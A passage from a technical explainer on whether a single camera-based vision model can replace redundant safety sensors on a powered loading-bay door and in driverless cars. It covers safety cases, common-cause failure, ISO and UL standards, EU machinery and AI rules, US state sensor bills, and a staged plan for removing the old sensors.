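
The table lists other possible explanations for each result. Its last row comes from Miller's account of a Tesla report on FSD used with a driver supervising.

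| Fleet | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless (Waymo) | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for humans | City streets only; many empty cars; adjustments to the human figures |
| Waymo, driverless (Teoh and colleagues) | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | Researchers' judgement of what people report; only 64 crashes |
| Tesla, driverless (Motorhead) | 24 crashes of any severity in nearly 2 million miles | Minor crashes count too; remote staff were driving in three of Tesla's crashes after January 2026 |
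| Tesla with a driver (Miller) | One major collision per 2.9 million miles, against one per 505,000 for average US drivers | The driver can prevent crashes; different roads and newer cars |

Dividing the 24 crashes by the mileage gives 12 per million miles, which isn't comparable with Waymo's 0.67 because Tesla's figure includes minor scrapes and Waymo's counts only injuries. The mileage is also uncertain. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it wasn't clear whether this included miles with a supervisor. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving about seven times as far each week.

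More miles will reduce the uncertainty about each fleet's crash rate, but they won't isolate the effect of the sensors, because Waymo and Tesla also differ in their maps, software, cities and use of remote drivers. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also used lidar and radar, and it shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

A door's owner can run a much cleaner experiment by operating the camera alongside the old sensors for a few months before removing them, and recording the decisions of both. At the assumed error rates, the two would disagree about 2,200 times a year, and someone could check each disagreement on video. In about seven of them, either the camera or the sensors would have missed a person. Staged tests would still be necessary because comparing the recorded decisions would not identify people whom both missed.

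### When one good sensor beats two worse ones

If the door stops only when two sensors both detect a person, the pair misses at least as many people as the worse sensor does alone. A good camera therefore protects people better by itself than with any second sensor that can block its signal to stop.

If either of two sensors can stop the door, a single replacement has to miss fewer people than the two miss together. Suppose a new camera misses one person in 2,000, and each of two old sensors misses one in 100. If the old sensors' misses are independent, together they miss only one person in 10,000, fewer than the camera does. By the joint-miss formula, the camera misses fewer people than the pair once the correlation between the old sensors' misses exceeds about 0.04. The camera can also do better by covering places the old sensors didn't, as it did for people standing still outside the ultrasonic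 cone.

The owner can usually keep an old sensor alongside the new camera. The main argument for using the camera alone is false alarms. With both channels working and the lamps on, the door misses about one person in a million, but it misses everyone when staff bypass both to avoid needless stops. If staff would never bypass a camera used alone, bypassing the pair for just one closing in 1,000 cancels the pair's whole advantage. At 210 closings a day, that is about one bypassed closing every five days.

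## Judging whether the safety case still holds

The old loading-bay door came with a written argument for its safety, much of it about an infrared sensor and an ultrasonic sensor. If the owner removes the sensors, a reviewer has to find every claim that depended on them and decide whether new evidence can support it.

### How the door's safety case works

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the door stops before it touches anyone". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as a log of 3,000 staged tests without a miss. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here it has to include why the tests resembled real use, because 3,000 tests in daylight don't show whether the door stops in time at dusk.

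Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check. The top claim for the old door was that it was acceptably safe for staff on foot, by day and by night. Six smaller claims supported it.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | After consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect people under the door | The tests covered the situations that occur at the bay | Staged tests | Needs new tests, because the camera has different weaknesses |
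| The two sensors fail independently | They respond to heat and sound, through separate circuits | Wiring diagram, common cause analysis | Fails |
| Experience confirms the design | The door and its use have not changed in eight years | Accident book | Fails |
| The controller notices a dead sensor | Someone walking through the cone should trigger both | Controller log | Fails |
| One failure leaves some protection | The other sensor can still stop the door | Tests with one sensor unplugged | Fails |
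| The motor stops in time | The stopping distance is shorter than the margin | Measurements | Holds if the margin allows for the camera's response time |

The old safety case also overstated the protection, because neither sensor detected a person standing still outside the ultrasonic cone. It would be unfair to reject the camera for missing a standard that the old door didn't meet either.

### Four claims that fail

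The old argument for independence was that the sensors detected different physical signals. For example, a fleece that absorbs sound still gives off heat. The new door's person and distance outputs both come from the same picture, and in the invented trials they missed the same people far more often than independent outputs would. A supplier may still argue that the outputs are partly independent, but only a count of how often both miss the same person can support this.

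Past experience is limited evidence of safety, even for the old door. In eight years, at ten people a day, about 29,200 people were under the door as it closed. If none were injured, the owner can claim with 95% confidence that the door injures fewer than about one in 10,000. But at the estimated miss rate of 1.04%, the sensors missed about 300 of these people, who all got out of the way. The accident book is therefore not evidence that the sensors worked well, and it contains no information about the camera. Records from a supplier's other doors are relevant only if those doors have the same camera, network version, mounting height and lighting.

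Comparing the old sensors revealed faults because they usually responded to the same people. Of every 64 people who triggered the ultrasonic sensor, 60 were walking and should have triggered the infrared sensor too. If five people in a row triggered only the ultrasonic sensor, the chance that all five were standing still was about one in a million, so the infrared sensor had probably failed. A pallet also triggers only the ultrasonic sensor, so a real controller would wait for a longer run. Even if detection took a week, a sensor that fails once in 50 years would have an undetected fault only 0.04% of the time, compared with 1% under yearly tests.

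Comparing two outputs of one network reveals much less. At least one output was wrong in 64 of the 400 invented trials. The outputs disagreed in 24 of these, so comparing them would have revealed an error. The door failed to stop only in the other 40, when both outputs wrongly indicated a clear path.

The claim about a single failure also has to change. The old door could still protect some people and keep working when one sensor failed, but the new door has to stay still when its camera fails. The owner must therefore replace the claim that one failure leaves some protection with the claim that the controller's monitor detects a failure and stops the door in time, and must provide separate evidence that the monitor does this.

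### What the car standards require

No single standard covers all of this. The car standards don't apply to a door, but its owner can borrow their methods.

| Document | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Vehicle functions that work as designed but not well enough |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for driverless cars and other autonomous products |
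| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI in road vehicles |
| ISO 13849-1 | Fourth, 2023 | Safety-related controls of machines |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Series in three parts | AI in safety functions, in any industry |

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement at level D, the strictest, between two independent elements, either both at level B or one at C and one at A. Each element must be able to meet the requirement by itself. If a carmaker has split obstacle detection between a camera and a radar, both at level B, and then removes the radar, the camera must meet level D alone. Getting it there takes far more work than you would expect from the radar's price.

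To show that elements are independent, engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis. It covers common causes and cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail. The standard lists typical links between elements, including shared resources, shared information inputs and parts of the same type. Two heads on one encoder share an input by design. If the distance output works only inside the outlines of detected people, there is also a cascading failure, because when the model misses a person it gives no distance to them.

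A network can miss a crouching worker in a sharp picture without any malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a navy jacket at dusk, and sort situations into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They try to make the known hazardous situations safe and to find the unknown ones. A sensor may have protected people in unknown situations, so removing it can make the car or door more dangerous without changing the list of known hazards.

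UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case, have an independent assessor examine it and keep checking it against measurements from real use. Anyone who claims credit for redundancy has to justify it, including the assumption that the redundant parts won't fail together. The standard doesn't prescribe particular sensors or set pass marks, so a camera-only car can satisfy it in principle if the developer supports the safety case's top claim without relying on redundancy between sensors.

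### A certification result that depends on one sensor

ISO 13849-1 does apply to machines such as the door. It grades safety functions from performance level a to e, and an assessor finds the required level from three judgements. For the door, these are that it can cause serious injury as it closes, that people are under it fairly rarely and briefly, and that someone reading a delivery note with their back to it may not get away in time. Together they give a required level of d, which corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation.

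Suppose the door has the best combination from the earlier comparison, a camera and ultrasonic sensors that cover the whole opening, each with its own relay contact. The owner wants to remove the ultrasonic sensors because the network also estimates distance, and the assessor accepts the network as part of a safety channel, although ISO 13849-1 has no method of its own for rating networks. The rating then depends on the structure, how long each channel lasts before a dangerous failure, and the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect.

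| | Camera and ultrasonic sensors | Camera alone | Camera alone with better self-tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Category 3: one fault does not remove the protection | Category 2: one channel with automatic tests | Category 2 |
| Average time to a dangerous failure, per channel | 50 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| Dangerous failures that tests detect | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Performance level | d | c | d |
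| Meets the required level | Yes | No | Yes, on paper |

The camera is the same in the first two columns, but the door loses its certification because removing the ultrasonic sensors changes the structure. Better self-tests can recover level d in the calculation, but Category 2 requires tests to run at least 100 times as often as someone needs the protection, or to run each time it is needed and stop the door in time. One check before each closing gives only 21 checks for every person under the door. Checking ten times a second while the door moves would easily meet the first requirement.

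As the last column shows, a certificate can be misleading because the performance level calculation counts only broken parts. A network that misses every crouching worker gets the same performance level as one that misses none. The owner therefore needs both the certificate for the equipment and the staged tests for the network.

A supplier might argue that the camera alone meets Category 3 because its person and distance outputs are two channels. But Category 3 also requires at least 65 of 100 points on a checklist of measures against common cause failure, where each measure earns full points or none.

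| Measure | Full points | Camera and ultrasonic sensors | Two outputs of one camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signal paths | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Different technologies or physical principles | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overheating and similar | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure analysis during design | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trained designers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
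| Protection against electromagnetic interference and contamination | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Protection against heat, vibration and humidity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 60 |

The two outputs score just below the pass mark. Five points for well-tried components would bring them up to it, even though a single smashed lens disables both. The checklist, like the one behind the beta factor, assumes that there are two channels. A reviewer should therefore first apply the basic Category 3 rule that no single fault may remove the protection. Two outputs of one camera fail that rule regardless of their score.

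### Documents written for learned models

Older standards gave little guidance on neural networks. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence mainly as a way to correct faults and recommends against it at every integrity level except the lowest.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicles with AI. It treats the collection, labelling and maintenance of data as safety work, so the instructions given to annotators who overlooked crouching people are evidence that a reviewer can inspect. It is a publicly available specification, which carries less authority than a full ISO standard.

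For other industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. The uses range from models that make the safety decision to models kept separate so that they can't interfere with it. ISO/IEC TS 22440 builds on the report and adds requirements, guidance and worked examples. Under this classification, the owner has a practical reason to keep the ultrasonic channel. If that channel can meet the certified requirement by itself, and the camera can only add stops, the owner doesn't need to prove much about the network. If the camera is the only sensor, the network makes the safety decision and needs the strongest evidence.

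### European rules for machines that use AI

A powered door is also a machine under European law. The new regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article by the French workplace-safety body Eurogip. Some older guides give 14 January, which the EU later corrected, as a table by the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions shows. Industry representatives asked for the AI provisions to start at least 24 months later, according to IBF Solutions, but the regulation's January date still stood after a reform in July 2026.

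The regulation, as the EU adopted it in 2023, requires manufacturers to involve an independent assessment body in approving safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is open to dispute whether that wording covers a network that a supplier trains once and then freezes. The owner should get the supplier's interpretation in writing, because it determines whether an outside body will examine the network.

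An owner who fits a camera to an existing door can also take on a manufacturer's duties. This happens when the original manufacturer didn't plan the change and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the door needs new protective devices and changes to its safety controls. Whoever makes such a substantial modification has to assess the altered machine as if they had built it.

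Until last summer, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was due to apply further requirements directly to safety components like the door's camera. The reform, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Eurogip. It took machinery and its AI safety components out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, by two trade union officials (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to write the corresponding safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. For AI embedded in products generally, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. A note for the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the changes to the machinery rules also apply in Northern Ireland.

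In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards developed for the AI Act to help show that a machine complies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Where no such standard exists, they still have to assess the risks, using current technical standards and, to avoid liability, the state of scientific knowledge. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that legislation doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake doesn't recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure, so the driver can't prove that the machine was at fault. An owner who buys a camera for the door before 2028 can prevent that situation by requiring record-keeping in the purchase contract.

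### When removing a sensor leaves the case intact

Replacing separate sensors with one vision model undermines a safety case when a claim relied on a removed sensor and nothing else now supports that claim. An automatic fire door is the worst example, because it can't just stay open when smoke blocks the camera's view. If the camera is the door's only sensor, the safety case fails no matter how well the model performs in good light.

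If the old safety case never credited a sensor, removing it breaks no claim in that case. This is true of the loading bay's photocell, which nobody relied on to stop the door. But the reviewer should check the list of undeclared functions before accepting that a sensor didn't matter.

The safety case can also hold if the machine can stop safely, but only to the extent that the monitor detects failures. In the earlier example, darkness caused 3,000 misses per million people. A monitor that holds the door open in 90% of those cases reduces the number to 300. The 990 misses with the lamps on remain, because the pictures look normal and the monitor does not react.

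The owner can remove claims that the camera can't support by restricting the operating conditions. For example, "by day and by night" could become "when the floor receives at least 50 lux", if tests at 50 lux gave good results. Something other than the camera has to enforce the limit, such as a photocell that blocks the motor. A notice asking staff to switch on the lamps isn't enough, because they will forget on their busiest evenings.

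If an independent channel can stop the door by itself, most of the old safety case still holds. The reviewer then has to check that the channel covers the same people, since an ultrasonic sensor with a narrow cone supports the safety claim only inside that cone.

None of these conditions is necessary if the target is modest and testing shows that the camera misses fewer people than the old pair did. About 3,000 staged tests without a miss would show that it misses far fewer. The safety case would then rest on direct measurement and wouldn't need independence. For a target of one miss in a million, the owner could never run enough realistic tests, so these conditions still apply.

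### Rules that prescribe sensors and rules that test performance

The New Jersey Legislature's bill *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would set up a three-year pilot programme for driverless cars, with requirements for both equipment and results. Each car would need a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" able to detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, so that the car can avoid them while coming to a safe stop. Before removing the human driver, a company would have to complete 50,000 miles on the state's roads without a major incident for which the car was at fault. It would also have to submit an assessment supporting its safety claims.

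The bill doesn't name radar or lidar. DeMattia, in *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech*, considers this an advantage, because naming hardware could slow progress when new kinds of sensor appear. The wording also ties the extra sensors to a purpose, so ultrasonic parking sensors would not satisfy it, even though they use a different signal. Their range is only a few metres, and a car travelling at 25 metres a second needs about 52 metres to brake.

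Senator Andrew Zwicker, a physicist and the bill's main sponsor, says there isn't enough evidence that a single kind of sensor with software can handle what human drivers can. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a leading author of UL 4600, goes further, saying that driving around the clock on most public roads in New Jersey needs lidar today, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors*.

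Tesla's *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* calls the bill a ban on Tesla and asks for a technology-neutral law based on outcomes. It adds that 578 people died on New Jersey's roads last year and that delaying driverless cars delays a benefit. Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla’s camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo* reports that many owners feared losing their driver assistance and that Zwicker's office received about 4,000 protest emails in one day. Zwicker replied that the sensor rule covers only driverless commercial fleets. In *Elon Musk’s Stubborn Insistence on Cameras Could Get Tesla’s Robotaxis Banned*, Gil (2026) cites Musk's objection that conflicting sensor readings make a car less safe.

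Tesla's request for a rule about outcomes is reasonable in principle, but the bill's own outcome test shows how weak such a rule can be. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The bill doesn't define "major incident", but if it means an injury crash, a car with that rate has an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. A car with five times that rate still has a 39% chance. A convincing mileage test would have to be so long that only companies with large fleets could finish it. The sensor rule takes an afternoon to check and applies before anyone rides in the car.

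The sensor rule has weaknesses too. It covers camera failure, but perhaps not cases where the camera works and the network misses a pedestrian. It also doesn't require the extra sensors to be independent. A car with a fusion model like BEVFusion, which works without cameras but not without lidar, might satisfy the bill and still depend on one kind of sensor.

A better rule would serve the same purpose without specifying the number of sensors. Inspectors could blind all the cameras of a moving car on a test track, then place a dummy in its path and require the car to stop without hitting it. They could repeat the test for the other kinds of sensor, disabling one kind at a time. Any design that passed would be legal. A car with only cameras would almost certainly fail the first test, so this rule would not satisfy Tesla, but Tesla could no longer object that the law prescribes hardware.

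The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2026) puts the same idea in its definition of a "fully autonomous vehicle", which must have two or more distinct kinds of sensor that can detect and track obstacles when the cameras fail. The bill would allow only these vehicles to drive without a human, only in Albany and Rensselaer counties, and only until July 2028. It has no equivalent of New Jersey's 50,000 miles, so it relies more heavily on the sensor rule. The Assembly has an identical bill, and a separate statewide bill contains nearly the same sensor clause.

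New Jersey's Senate Transportation Committee unanimously approved the state's sensor mandate bill, according to New Jersey Globe's *Senate panel approves bill that would create autonomous vehicle pilot program*. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* is the bill's referral to the Senate Budget and Appropriations Committee on 11 May 2026, and Gil expected a vote later in the year. The Next Web was therefore premature in writing in July that New Jersey was about to become the first state to enact such a mandate. New York's bill was still in the Transportation Committee in July, according to the New York State Senate. Governor Hochul had dropped her own plan for driverless pilots in February, and no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state by September, according to Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on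 Self-Driving Cars*.

### Questions for the reviewer

These questions apply to the door and, with small changes, to a car or any other machine. The second column lists answers that should delay approval.

| Question | Answer that should hold up approval |
|---|---|
| Which claims relied on the removed sensor, including claims that never named it? | "None", without an inventory or tests with the sensor unplugged |
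| What do the remaining channels share, from the light source to the motor? | A diagram with separate boxes for two outputs of one network |
| How often did all the stopping outputs miss the same person? | A separate score for each output |
| Which difficult conditions did the tests combine? | Each condition on its own |
| What share of the system's actual misses did the monitor catch? | Its accuracy on dirty or dark pictures in general |
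| How far does the door travel between the loss of a usable picture and a full stop? | The network's response time only |
| What happens if the camera's signal ends? | The door keeps moving until an alarm arrives |
| What enforces the limits on light and weather? | The same camera, or a notice on the wall |
| Which software version did the evidence cover, and who can change it? | The supplier installs updates without a new test |
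| What will the system record if the door strikes someone? | Only the time and the fact that the door stopped |

The New Jersey bill would require driverless cars to keep data from 30 seconds before a collision, including sensor inputs and system failures. The door should similarly keep the pictures, the network's scores and the relay commands, so that an investigator can tell whether a failure came from a dark picture or a network error.

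### Removing the old sensors in stages

The owner can collect much of the missing evidence without putting anyone at extra risk by running the camera alongside the old sensors, which can keep protecting people.

| Stage | What can stop the door | What the owner learns | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Camera records only | Infrared and ultrasonic sensors | Whom the camera would have missed, and how many needless stops it would have caused | The camera meets limits that the owner set in advance, in every season |
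| 2. Everything can stop the door | All three | Whether staff tolerate the extra stops, and which sensor was ever the only one to detect someone | The infrared sensor adds nothing that the other two miss |
| 3. Infrared sensor records only | Camera and ultrasonic sensor | Whether the first removal costs any protection | The case survives without the ultrasonic sensor |
| 4. Ultrasonic sensor records only | Camera | Whether the camera copes alone | A full year without an unexplained miss |

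The first stage has to include a winter. If 3,650 people a year pass under the closing door, the earlier assumptions imply that the camera would miss about 11 of them in the dark. If the bay closes at six in the evening, nearly all of those misses would happen between November and February, so a trial from April to September could record no misses.

In the second stage, the owner looks for occasions when only one sensor detected a person. If the infrared sensor was never the only one to detect someone during a year, the owner can claim with 95% confidence that people depend on it alone in at most one case in about 1,200. Even one case in which only an old sensor detected someone deserves an investigation. If the cause is missing from the common cause analysis, the owner should add it and repeat the tests before moving on.

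The infrared sensor is removed first because the camera replaces most of what it does in good light. The ultrasonic sensor is removed last because it also works in the dark. Many doors should always keep it, which makes the third stage their final design. The fourth stage is acceptable only if the door meets one of the other conditions for keeping the safety case valid, for example if a photocell stops the door from moving in poor light and tests support the camera's miss rate in good light.

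A new version of the network makes a year of records less relevant. The owner can save the pictures from the first two stages and run each new version on them overnight, paying special attention to the people earlier versions missed. The saved pictures can't test changes to the camera's exposure or compression, so those changes need new trials at the door. Until the new version has passed, the old sensors should be able to stop the door again, so their brackets, cables and relay contacts have to stay in place after the fourth stage begins.
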